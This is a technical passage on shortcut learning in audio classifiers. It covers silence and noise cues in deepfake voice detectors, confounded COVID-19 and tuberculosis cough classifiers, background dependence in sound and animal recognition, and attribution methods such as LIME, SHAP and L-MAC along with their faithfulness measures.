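| Non-speech set to zero | 0.6 / 0.6 | 90.5 / 27.1 | 65.1 / 1.6 |
| Mu-law coding | 0.4 / 1.6 | 82.0 / 1.6 | 8.3 / 1.8 |

Unfamiliar noise alone raised AASIST's error rate to 14.7%. The rest of the increase to almost 100% came from the link between noise and label in the training data. Mu-law coding barely affected AASIST in any condition, although the older model relied on it heavily. AASIST was trained with RawBoost, which distorts recordings at random, and this may have made it less sensitive to some of the changes.

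Loudness was a weak cue for both models. This may be because the changed recordings had random levels, many of which probably also occurred among the unchanged ones, so loudness did not reliably distinguish the two.

Shim and colleagues also fitted a linear model to the scores, which shows how far apart the two classes were on average. In their model, the gap between the average genuine score and the average fake score is

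- d + 2β if the change affects the same class in training and testing
- d − 2β if it switches classes

Here d is the ordinary separation between the classes, and β is the effect of the planted cue. For the older model with added noise, d was 0.12 and β was 0.53 on a standardised scale. The gap was therefore about 1.19 when the noise stayed with the same class and −0.95 when it switched classes. For loudness, d was 0.81 and β was only 0.002.

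These experiments show which cues a detector would use if a collection linked them to the labels, but not that ASVspoof 2019 contains such a link, for example between noise and label. Tests that trained on the original recordings and changed only one class of test recordings are more informative about that. When zeros replaced the non-speech in the genuine test recordings, the older model's EER was 87.2%, compared with 1.8% when the fakes had the zeros. It had evidently learned from the original data to treat such silence as a sign of a fake. AASIST's EER stayed below 2% in both cases.

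### Testing a detector for reliance on silence

Rubio and colleagues looked for differences in how the genuine and fake recordings were typically produced, then changed those features and observed a modern detector's decisions.

For the first step, they measured 11 properties of each recording, such as the length of the opening non-speech, and compared how the values were distributed in the two classes. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of genuine and fake recordings with value x, and M(x) is the average of the two, it is

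JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log2(P(x) / M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log2(Q(x) / M(x))

With this logarithm, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose 90% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes start with a long silence. The average of the two shares is 50%, and the divergence is 0.53. If the shares were 60% and 40%, the divergence would be only 0.03.

The non-speech properties strongly separated real recordings from fakes in both the training and evaluation data of ASVspoof 2019. They were less informative in the 2021 evaluation data and hardly informative in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data. The divergence between real and fake recordings in their opening non-speech varied widely by faking method. For some methods, it was so high that the length of the opening silence alone would almost identify the fakes.

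The detector combined a pretrained speech encoder, XLS-R-300M, with a smaller network that produced the score. Rubio and colleagues trained five versions. Three used only RawBoost to vary the training recordings, and one of these kept the encoder frozen. The other two used a broader mix of changes, including trimming the non-speech.

They then altered the test recordings in three ways. They added four seconds of zeros or white noise at the start or end, removed part of the frequency range, and changed the noise level or peak volume. They altered only the fakes in one set of tests and all the recordings in another.

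To measure the damage, they used a cost that adds up the share of genuine recordings rejected and the share of fakes accepted, each multiplied by a fixed weight. By the usual convention, a cost of 1 is the least that a program could achieve by giving every recording the same answer. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest cost on unaltered recordings, kept it fixed, and calculated the relative change:

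δ = (cost after the change − cost before) / cost before

With four seconds of zeros before each fake, δ was 63.73 for the fully trained RawBoost model and 0.49 for the corresponding model trained with trimming. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the RawBoost model relies on silence and that training with trimming leaves the models "fully decoupled" from it.

### What the relative figures hide

The contrast is much smaller in absolute terms. The RawBoost model's cost started at only 0.004, so a rise of 63.73 times that amount brought it to about 0.26. The model trained with trimming, supposedly the repaired one, rose from 0.203 to about 0.30, so its cost was higher both before and after the change. The table shows the costs on ASVspoof 2019 for all five versions, calculated from the published relative changes and rounded.

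| Training | Unaltered | Zeros before fakes only | Zeros before all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawBoost, frozen encoder | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| RawBoost | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| With trimming | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| RawBoost, ASVspoof 5 data added | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With trimming, ASVspoof 5 data added | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Adding the zeros to all the recordings reverses the order of the two models, with 0.26 for the RawBoost model and 0.18 for the one trained with trimming. The result for fakes alone is more relevant to an attacker, who can add silence to a fake but cannot edit other people's genuine recordings. The result for all recordings is closer to what would happen if a telephone service added a pause to every call.

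Comparing the last two columns also shows the effect of adding silence to the genuine recordings. For the model trained with trimming on the 2019 data, adding silence to the fakes raised the cost by about 0.10, because more of them passed as genuine. Adding it to the genuine recordings as well lowered the cost by about 0.12, because fewer of them were rejected. Silence made both classes look more genuine to the model, and the two effects on the cost nearly cancelled out. The model therefore still responded to silence in the direction expected from the shortcut.

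The model trained with trimming on both collections did the opposite, as silence made both classes look more fake to it, and the cost for all recordings doubled. The silence cue in ASVspoof 2019 is hard to reconcile with this result, which may be a reaction to unfamiliar input. As Rubio and colleagues acknowledge, four seconds is much longer than the silences in the training data, so their tests do not show how the models respond to silences of ordinary length.

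The models normally receive inputs of about 4.04 seconds, so if the software added four seconds of zeros at the start and then cut the recording to that length, almost no speech would remain. This probably did not happen, because the model trained with trimming still detected fakes well when every recording began with zeros.

The relative formula also exaggerates the difference between collections. With white noise added before the fakes, δ for the RawBoost model was 65.95 on ASVspoof 2019 but only 0.67 on ASVspoof 2021. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the weaker link between silence and label in the 2021 data. But the model's original cost on the 2021 data was 0.302, so the increase was about 0.20, compared with 0.26 on the 2019 data. Most of the hundredfold drop in δ comes from dividing by a larger original cost.

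Even so, the RawBoost model may treat silence as a sign of genuine speech. Its cost rose from almost zero to about 0.26 when the researchers added silence to fakes, and hardly changed further when they added it to genuine speech, as one would expect of such a detector. The result also agrees with that of Elabid and Arar, who removed silence instead and found higher error rates with a different encoder.

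It is less certain how much trimming helped, because the models trained with it also differed in other ways. Their training recordings had added echoes, background noise, simulated codecs and masked stretches, and they used a different method of padding short recordings. Any of these could have contributed to the difference. Isolating the effect of trimming would require training two models that differ only in that step.

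### Low frequencies, codecs and extra data

Removing frequencies below 2 kHz from all the recordings made every version perform worse. Rubio and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter removed legitimate evidence of synthesis. That is possible, but the band also contains most of the energy in speech, so the filtered recordings would have been very different from anything in training. Removing a shortcut in the same band would also cause a similar drop in performance.

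The results for fakes alone make the researchers' explanation less convincing. If the filter hid traces of synthesis, more of the filtered fakes should have passed, but for three of the five versions, fewer did. When the researchers filtered the genuine recordings too, the costs of these three rose to between 1.2 and 1.9, so most of the increase came from rejecting genuine speech. These detectors may treat missing low frequencies as a sign of a fake.

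For contrast, Rubio and colleagues used telephone codecs, their example of domain shift, which should harm all detectors alike. On ASVspoof 2021, the older mobile telephone codec GSM did the most damage, while G.722, a codec for higher-quality calls, did almost none. The researchers report relative increases of 0.81 for the RawBoost model and 0.68 for the one trained with trimming, and regard this similarity as characteristic of domain shift.

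The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the large difference in how these models respond to silence was measured on ASVspoof 2019. On the 2021 data used for the codec tests, adding zeros before the fakes raised the cost by 57% for the RawBoost model and by 29% for the other. The models could also show similar losses if both had learned to treat codec traces as a sign of a fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports this effect from training on neural-codec speech.

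Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data did not remove the dependence on silence. Because the organisers had trimmed only the evaluation recordings, the combined training collection separated the classes by silence even more clearly than before. The RawBoost model trained on it still had a δ of 15.60 with zeros added before the fakes. The extra data did lower the absolute cost after the change, to about 0.10 from 0.26.

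But training on the combined data made the detector more sensitive to noise. With noise about a third as strong as the speech added to all the recordings, the cost was about 0.02 for the RawBoost model trained on the 2019 data and 0.30 for the one trained on both collections. Altering only the fakes raised the second model's cost to just 0.015, so nearly all of the increase came from the model rejecting genuine speech. The added recordings had increased the differences in loudness between genuine and fake recordings, in both the speech and the non-speech, and Rubio and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to use these differences.

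## Testing on new people, places and recording devices

An auditor can edit only those cues in a recording that someone has thought of and that software can alter. Editing cannot show how a classifier would perform if people had joined the study for different reasons. Testing that requires different recordings, which an auditor can obtain in three main ways. In the table, a confound is any property other than the target that differs between the labels.

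| Test set | How to make it | What a good score can rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Use a collection that other people made, without retraining | Dependence on quirks of the original collection, including unsuspected ones, unless both collections share them | Comparable labels are hard to find, and a bad score has many possible causes |
| Matched | Select recordings so that suspected confounds are equally common under each label | Dependence on the matched properties | It requires good records and discards much of the data |
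| Crossed | Combine every target sound with every background or device | Dependence on the background or device | The number of combinations grows quickly, and mixed recordings may be unrealistic |

When accuracy drops on an external collection, a shortcut may have stopped working, or domain shift may have obscured the right cue. Suppose a cough classifier was trained on recordings from a hospital where patients used headsets and healthy volunteers used telephones. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 70% at a second hospital, where half the patients and half the healthy people use each device. The overall accuracy is the same whether or not the classifier relies on the device, but the accuracy for each combination of health status and device can differ. If the classifier is still right for 90% of patients with headsets and healthy people with telephones, but for only 50% of the others, it is probably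 using the device. If it is right for 70% of people in each of the four groups, the device is not acting as a shortcut, and something else about the new hospital makes the task harder.

### COVID-19 from coughs

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) reported one of the best-known early results on detecting COVID-19 from coughs. In April and May 2020, volunteers recorded coughs through a website and reported their symptoms and diagnosis, which could come from an official test, a doctor or their own judgement. The researchers took all of the roughly 2,660 infected participants and an equal number of others, trained a classifier on 4,256 of these people and tested it on the remaining 1,064. Among those with an official test result, it detected 98.5% of infections and correctly classified 94.2% of uninfected people, with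 an AUC of 0.97.

Any cue present throughout the collection, such as language, could have raised these scores. Laguarta and colleagues had pretrained part of their network to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, which it did with 86% accuracy. This part contributed the most useful features. If infection was more common among volunteers who spoke one of the languages, those features could have helped predict infection without any sign of illness.

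Many similar results followed. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. For their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people between March 2021 and March 2022. All had taken a PCR test, and 23,514 were infected. Each person read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once and then coughed three times.

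The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and trained three kinds of classifier. The table gives the AUC of a version of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer on three test sets.

| Recording | Random division | New locations and groups | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Breathing out | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

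For the second test set, the researchers held back selected locations, ethnic groups and first languages. For the third, they matched participants as follows:

1. Put people in the same group only if they share a recruitment channel, ten-year age band and gender, and give the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all.
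2. In each group, count the infected and uninfected people and take the smaller number of each at random. A group with 40 infected and 9 uninfected people contributes 9 of each.
3. Combine the groups.

Matching left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. It also reduced a separate test set of later participants from 30,824 to 4,196. On that later set, the AUC for the sentence was 0.818 before matching and 0.621 after. Testing in new places and on later dates had therefore revealed little of the problem, because the participants had still joined the study in the same way.

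### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

Participants came through two channels. NHS Test and Trace was the national testing service, and REACT was a survey that tested a random sample of people in England. Together they produced the link between symptoms and infection:

1. Most people in Test and Trace had taken a test because they had symptoms. Infected people without symptoms had less reason to get tested, so few of them entered the study this way.
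2. REACT tested people whether or not they felt ill, and it supplied a higher proportion of uninfected participants.
3. In the combined collection, about 96% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 27% of uninfected people.
4. Any audible sign of illness therefore predicted infection, even a blocked nose caused by a cold, and training rewarded classifiers for using it.

Coppock and colleagues compare the study with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected, and 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected have symptoms. Infected people with symptoms were about 26 times as common in the study as in that population, while infected people without symptoms were only about twice as common. Statisticians call enrolment a collider because both infection and symptoms influence it. Looking only at enrolled people strengthens the correlation between infection and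 symptoms, from 0.15 in the illustrative population to 0.66 in the study.

A single yes/no question about symptoms would have identified infected people about as well as the audio did. The AUC of such a question is the average of the share of infected people who have symptoms and the share of uninfected people who don't.

| People tested | Yes/no question | Audio classifier |
|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.85 |
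| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Equal scores don't prove that the classifier detected symptoms, but together with the drop after matching they make it the likeliest explanation.

The researchers also trained a classifier on a fuller questionnaire about symptoms and personal details. In the simulated general population, it had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for audio and 0.787 for both together. The gain from adding audio is small but too large to be due to chance, so the paper's title is a little too strong. It is less clear whether the gain has any practical value, because when Coppock and colleagues estimated how many infections each method would prevent, neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was better in every setting.

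### What matching can remove

COVID-19 causes coughs, so a cough is some evidence of infection. When each infected person with a cough is matched to an uninfected person with one, detecting a cough no longer improves a classifier's score. The matched score of 0.62 therefore understates how much information about infection a recording contains.

Coppock and colleagues removed this information deliberately, since asking people about their symptoms is simpler than making a recording. They acknowledge exceptions, such as passive monitoring and people with a reason to lie. Detecting symptoms would be part of the purpose of a system that listens for coughs in a waiting room, so a sample of the people who wait there would test it better than a matched set.

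Matching can also leave confounds in place. Participants may have had unreported symptoms or recorded themselves in different surroundings. In one check, the researchers replaced each infected person's acoustic measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. The AUC of a simpler classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55 rather than to 0.50, which they read as a hint of unmeasured confounds. They call these checks inconclusive.

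### Tuberculosis and the recording device

Cough screening for tuberculosis has since had similar trouble. In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three public collections and tested each on the others. Their best network, trained on recordings from Zambia, had an AUC of 0.76 on Zambian recordings and 0.58 on CODA, a collection from seven countries. They also cite a test in Peru of models from a competition based on CODA. The models' scores fell from 0.69–0.74 on the original data to 0.48–0.62 in Peru, although the recording procedure was very similar.

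Scores on CODA suggest that a leading competition model used a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the model and averaged its scores by country. Among people without tuberculosis, the average score was about 12 points higher in a country whose infection rate was 10 percentage points higher. A model that relied only on signs of the disease would have given these people similar scores in every country. Countries used different telephones, so the model could have been recognising the telephone or some other local feature. With a second model, for which the researchers balanced countries within each label and made several other changes, the difference was about 3 points. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on at most seven countries.

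In the Zambian collection, several devices often recorded the same coughs at once, so models could be trained on one device and tested on the others. They usually did worse on the others. Because the device was constant during training, it could not have predicted the label, so this loss is a clear case of domain shift. When tested on recordings from a professional recorder, models trained on single telephones had AUCs of 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725, and a model trained on all three telephones had an AUC of 0.732. Training on all three was better than training on the average single telephone, but only slightly better than training on the best one.

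Differences between populations could also explain poor transfer. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on clinical facts such as age, HIV status and weight loss. The version trained in Zambia scored 0.66 on CODA, better than the audio model's 0.58, and they conclude that recording conditions are probably the main problem. Results from a third collection, made in Nairobi, support that conclusion less well. There the clinical model scored 0.65, while the audio model scored 0.63 on spontaneous coughs and 0.74 on deliberate ones. The researchers also think that coughs may contain real information about tuberculosis, since external scores were often above chance.

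### Changing the background in SpurAudio

Crossing is easier with everyday sounds, because software can mix them. *SpurAudio* took target sounds and backgrounds from five public collections and paired each type of target with four unrelated types of background. The background was 8 decibels quieter than the target, a difference typical of noisy daily life. Annotators rated the mixtures and kept 16,378 of 50,116, rejecting, for example, those in which the background drowned out the target. The design is only partly crossed, since no target appears with every background.

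The few-shot methods it tests get one or five examples of each label and then classify new clips. In one version of the task, the new clips have the same types of background as the examples. In the other, the backgrounds change, and a target may appear with a background that accompanied a different target in the examples.

The researchers tried 26 methods on a small network. Some compare new clips with the examples, some retrain part of the network, and others, called transductive, analyse all the unlabelled clips together. With five examples per label, every method did 1 to 13 percentage points worse when the backgrounds changed. The losses were mostly smaller with one example per label, perhaps because five examples with similar backgrounds make the background look like part of the label.

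The researchers then combined 11 methods with large pretrained encoders. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three methods with five examples, on a small network (ResNet12) and two large encoders. Accuracy with the same backgrounds comes first, followed by accuracy with changed ones. Proto averages each label's example vectors and chooses the nearest average. Hela-VFA is sensitive to the length of the vectors, and Proto-LP is transductive, meaning it also uses the unlabeled test examples to make its predictions.

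| Method | ResNet12 | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto | 79.3 / 68.9 | 95.9 / 87.4 | 94.7 / 85.0 |
| Hela-VFA | 64.3 / 55.6 | 93.7 / 76.5 | 94.7 / 80.1 |
| Proto-LP | 60.8 / 57.7 | 97.6 / 95.1 | 98.2 / 96.7 |

Large encoders raised accuracy but did not remove the dependence on background. With the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, Proto's error rate tripled from about 4% to 13%. Proto-LP lost much less accuracy, although its error rate still roughly doubled. It also needs a batch of unlabelled clips, which a system that must label each sound as it arrives would not have.

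Changed backgrounds might only be masking the target more, so the researchers also tested clips with no background. If masking were the only problem, these should have been the easiest. On average, methods did better on them than on clips with changed backgrounds but worse than on clips with the same backgrounds as the examples, so a familiar background had helped. Part of the difference may come from the mismatch between clean clips and noisy examples, but another test points to the methods using backgrounds as a shortcut. Accuracy fell further when every background from one label's examples also appeared in the new clips of all the other labels.

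### Moving animal recorders

Ecologists often train a model on recordings from a few sites and use it at others. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of African soundscapes, reports an accuracy of 0.70 when short clips from the same recording could appear in both training and test data, and 0.41 when they could not. A classifier of Puerto Rican species gave a confidence above 0.5 for only 0.1% of the African audio, which the paper describes as a failure. But low confidence is correct where those species do not live, so this result is not evidence of a shortcut or domain shift.

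Performance does not always drop much at new sites, even when location is a strong cue. Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, used underwater recordings from 20 stations off Atlantic Canada to predict whether a ship was within 50 kilometres. Ships were nearby in 0.5% of recordings from one deployment and 99.8% from another, so a classifier that recognised either deployment could almost always predict correctly. Yet the AUC fell only from 0.661 on a random split to 0.612 on unseen stations. The classifier received just five simple measurements, which identified the station in a different season 16% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. A network given the full spectrogram might have learned much more about each station.

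Most bird benchmarks change several conditions at once. BirdSet, for example, trains models on close-up recordings of single birds and tests them on recordings from stationary field recorders, which involve different devices, more noise and overlapping songs. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) at least rules out unfamiliar species as a cause of errors by training each model on the species it is tested on. *MAST* (2026) separates the effects of time and place by testing animal-sound detectors on new days at the training site and then at new sites. *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance* (2026) isolates the effect of distance by replaying calls of 20 species at seven distances, from 1 to 48 feet. Every species is played at every distance, so a model cannot use distance to identify the species.

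Classifiers that recognise individual animals are especially at risk of learning background sounds instead, because many animals stay in one territory with its own background sounds. Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species*, tested for this with classifiers trained to recognise individual little owls, tree pipits and chiffchaffs. When given recordings in which the target bird was silent, the classifiers still identified it better than chance.

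They then mixed each test song with background sound from another bird's territory. This strongly reduced performance only when the basic classifier was tested on chiffchaffs recorded in the same year as the training songs. An improved classifier, which used learned features and trained on songs mixed with the backgrounds of all the other birds, did not have this problem. When the test songs came from a later year, the added background made almost no difference, possibly because the old backgrounds were no longer useful.

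For chiffchaffs, the AUC was above 0.85 when the training and test songs came from the same year, but only about 0.60 when the test songs came from a later year. This drop could have several causes. Stowell and colleagues point out that the background may have changed, the birds may have moved, and male chiffchaffs can change the syllables in their songs. The classifier tested on the later year also had far less training data, about 32 songs per bird instead of nearly 400. Limiting the same-year classifier to 15 songs per bird reduced its AUC to between 0.70 and 0.80, so the shortage of data probably explains part of the drop, but not all.

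## Finding which part of a recording drove a decision

If a classifier does worse at a new hospital or against a new background, it probably depended on something that changed, but the test score does not show where in a recording to find it. Attribution methods try to locate it by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a single decision. Software usually displays these scores as a curve over time or a heat map over the spectrogram. The methods appeal to auditors because they can be used without first guessing the cue. If a classifier reacts to coughs, for example, the curve should peak at the coughs.

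### Hiding parts of a recording

Some methods hide parts of the recording and run the classifier again. The simplest, occlusion, hides one part at a time and records how much the score changes. Occlusion fails when two parts carry the same evidence. Suppose a clip has four segments, a bark fills the second and third, and the classifier can recognise a dog from either half of the bark. The table gives the classifier's output as log-odds, which the sigmoid function converts into a score.

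| Segments hidden | Log-odds for "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second | 2 | 0.88 |
| Third | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second and third | −2 | 0.12 |

Occlusion would give every segment a contribution of zero. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) avoids this by hiding random combinations. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) describes the procedure for spectrograms:

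1. Divide the recording into parts and write each altered version as a list of ones (part kept) and zeros (part hidden).
2. Create many such lists at random, hide the parts marked zero and run the classifier on each version.
3. Fit a simple model, g = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros v.

The weights w are the explanation. In the example, a fit to all combinations gives the second and third segments a weight of 2 each and the others zero. The fit is only approximate because a sum cannot represent "either half is enough", so it predicts 3 for the intact clip, where the classifier gave 2.

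SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts from a fully hidden recording, adds the parts back one by one and averages each part's effect over all possible orders. Whichever half of the bark returns first raises the log-odds by 4 and the other adds nothing, so each half gets 2 on average. Shapley values always add up to the difference in log-odds between the intact and the fully hidden recording, which is 4 here. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of parts that software has to approximate the average.

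The auditor also has to choose how to divide the recording into parts. SoundLIME, which *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) tests at length, cuts it into stretches of time, bands of frequency or rectangles of both. Since sounds overlap, a rectangle often contains several. *audioLIME* (2020) therefore first splits the recording with source-separation software, for example into vocals and drums, and hides whole sources. A listener can then play the sources that mattered. The method only works if the software can separate the sources in the recording, which is often possible for pop music but rarely for street noise.

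### A version with 100-millisecond segments

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, replaced LIME's sum with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Their procedure for one recording is:

1. Cut the recording into segments of 100 milliseconds, which makes 100 segments for a ten-second clip.
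2. Make about 3,000 altered versions. In each, hide 20%, 30% or 40% of the segments in blocks of one, three or five, and fill the gaps with zeros or noise.
3. Run the classifier on every version and note the log-odds of the label it gave the original.
4. Train the forest to predict the log-odds from the lists of ones and zeros.
5. Score each segment by how much the trees' splits on it improve the predictions, and scale the scores to add up to one.

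Trees can represent the rule "either half is enough". In the bark example, a tree can split first on whether the second segment is present and, if it is not, on whether the third is. This tree reproduces all the outputs exactly. Its first split accounts for a third of the reduction in variance and its second for two thirds. Other trees split on the third segment first, so on average each half of the bark gets an importance of 0.5.

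Bolaños and colleagues checked such curves on recordings in which the times of the target sound are known. They measured the AUC, which here is the chance that a segment inside the sound ranks above a segment outside it. For a classifier that detects the word "little" in audiobooks, every method they tried came close to 1. The other four tasks were detecting speech, music and dogs in AudioSet and counting kick drums. The random forest was the best method in all five. On the drums, its AUC approached 1 only when the researchers treated just the first quarter of a second of each hit, which contains most of the energy, as the target sound.

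Earlier evidence from speech sounds is also encouraging. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023), the best of several LIME variants placed the true segment among its top three in 96% of cases. According to the paper, this is much harder to check for whole words, because a speech recogniser may identify a word from distant context.

Bolaños and colleagues also tested whether the method can expose a shortcut. They added coughs to the "happy" recordings in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech, and trained a classifier on the result. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The curves located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, so a developer who knew nothing about the coughs would probably have noticed them. Coughs are a favourable case because they are short and easy to distinguish from speech.

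### Tracing the score back through the network

Hiding parts of a recording works on any classifier but can take thousands of runs per recording. Gradient-based methods need far fewer runs but require access to the inside of the network. The gradient for a spectrogram cell is the rate at which the score would change if the cell's value changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network.

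Changing a sound slightly can affect a model's output very differently from removing it. Suppose the output equals the energy of a bark up to 1, then stays at 1 for higher energies. At an energy of 2, a slight change leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero, but removing the bark would lower the output to 0.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, often a blank spectrogram, to the real one. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and zero along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in energy, 2, gives the correct contribution of 1. DeepLIFT also gives 1 here. It compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. Both methods depend on the choice of reference, and a blank spectrogram may not be the right one for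 a model that uses silence as evidence. SmoothGrad, a simpler variant, averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input.

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids. Each grid shows where the network detected a particular pattern. The map is

max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …)

where A₁ is the first grid and a₁ is the average gradient of the class score over that grid. If one pattern has a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 at some moment, and another has a weight of −1 and a strength of 1, the map shows 1 there. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the spectrogram, so its edges are blurred.

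### Rebuilding the evidence as sound

Some methods produce sound instead of a heat map. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, built explanations from a fixed set of sound components. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a spectrogram X as a product of two tables without negative numbers:

X ≈ W × H

Each column of W is a component, a typical pattern of energy across frequencies, such as that of an engine's hum. The matching row of H shows how strongly that component is present at each moment. Because no entry in W or H is negative, components can only add up, which tends to make them resemble parts of real sounds.

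The researchers learned 100 components from ESC-50, a collection of recordings of 50 types of everyday sound. They then trained a second network, the interpreter, which takes the output of the classifier's last few convolutional blocks and produces H. The interpreter's loss has three terms. The first is small if H predicts the classifier's output, the second if W × H reproduces the recording, and the third if few components are active.

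A component's relevance to a given label is its average strength times its weight for that label in the interpreter's last layer, divided by the largest such product. The software keeps the components whose relevance is above a threshold, then multiplies each cell's value by the fraction of the cell's estimated energy that those components account for. It uses the original phase to turn the result back into sound.

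The interpreter only approximates the classifier. On ESC-50, its top label matched the classifier's for 65.7% of clips, and its top five labels included the classifier's for 88.2%. For about a third of the clips, therefore, the explanation came from a network whose own top label was different. *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that trains both networks together and uses the interpreter's output as the final decision. This removes the disagreement, but deep layers still compute the strengths in H, so the strength of an "engine" component may depend on more than the engine.

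L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced, trains a decoder to produce a mask M from the classifier's four deepest layers. The mask selects parts of the ordinary spectrogram and not of the mel version, so the software can turn the selection back into sound with the original phase. In simplified form, the decoder minimises

λ₁ × loss(selected part) − λ₂ × loss(remainder) + R(M)

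The loss is again −ln(s), but s is now the score for the label the classifier gave the whole recording, whether or not that label was right. R(M) is a penalty that keeps the mask small. If the selected part scores 0.9 alone and the remainder scores 0.1, the first two terms give 0.11 − 2.30 = −2.19 with both weights set to 1. If both parts score the same, these terms sum to zero. An optional second stage makes the selection sound more like the original recording, which makes it more pleasant to hear but usually a little less faithful to the classifier.

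Later systems extend the idea. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) works on the waveform with a network designed for separating speakers, and listeners rated its audio quality higher. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) covers classifiers that compare a recording with any text label. *GRIDEX* (2026) links each claim about a synthetic voice to a region of the spectrogram, so a forensic examiner can check whether the described flaw is there, though this does not show whether a particular detector used it.

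### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model in fact used. The most common test removes the selected part and measures how far the output for the label falls:

faithfulness score = output for the whole recording − output without the selected part

If removing the selected components lowers the score for "dog" from 0.88 to 0.12, the faithfulness score is 0.76. Parekh and colleagues report a median of 0.113 on ESC-50 when they removed every component with a relevance above 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when they removed as many components at random. The selected components clearly mattered more than random ones, but the score for a typical clip fell by only 11 percentage points, so much of what the classifier used may have remained. With a relevance threshold of 0.9, the median was 0.002.

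Fidelity usually means agreement between the explanation and the classifier, as in the interpreter's 65.7%. Input fidelity is the share of recordings that keep their label when the classifier receives only the selected part. Usage varies between papers, and some use "fidelity" for the fall in the output, so an auditor should check the formula.

Paissan and colleagues compared several methods on ESC-50 clips mixed with speech about half as strong as the target sound. The table includes a mask that selects everything.

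| Explanation | Faithfulness score | Input fidelity | Clips with a higher score from the selected part alone | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Listen to Interpret | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.73 | 20% | 0.22 |
| L-MAC | 0.33 | 0.83 | 71% | 0.05 |
| Everything selected | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

The last row has the best faithfulness score and input fidelity, although it explains nothing. These two measures are informative only when read together with the size of the mask. L-MAC comes close to the last row's scores with a small mask. This is a good result, but L-MAC's training objective rewards almost exactly what the measures test. SHAP selected so little that it had little chance of scoring well. L-MAC was also much weaker on clips with ordinary background noise, where the classifier gave the selected part the same label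 as the full clip only 42% of the time.

### Why hiding sound can mislead

All these measures are based on the assumption that a falling score means lost evidence, but the score may fall only because the input is unfamiliar to the model. Cutting a waveform abruptly to zero spreads energy over many frequencies, like a click. Parekh and colleagues warn that removal can add such artifacts with unpredictable effects, so they report medians. In their 2026 work on recurring concepts, Bolaños and colleagues kept only the most important segments of applause clips and used audio-language models to describe them. The descriptions mentioned a "beep", apparently because half of the clips contained music, which the software had cut into short pieces.

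Zeros can also change how an encoder represents the sound that remains, as Elabid and Arar found with padding.

Silence can also be a cue. If a detector associates silence with genuine speech, blanking out part of a fake voice can make the recording seem more genuine in two ways, by removing any evidence of fakery in that part and by adding silence. The map then shows the whole effect as coming from the hidden speech.

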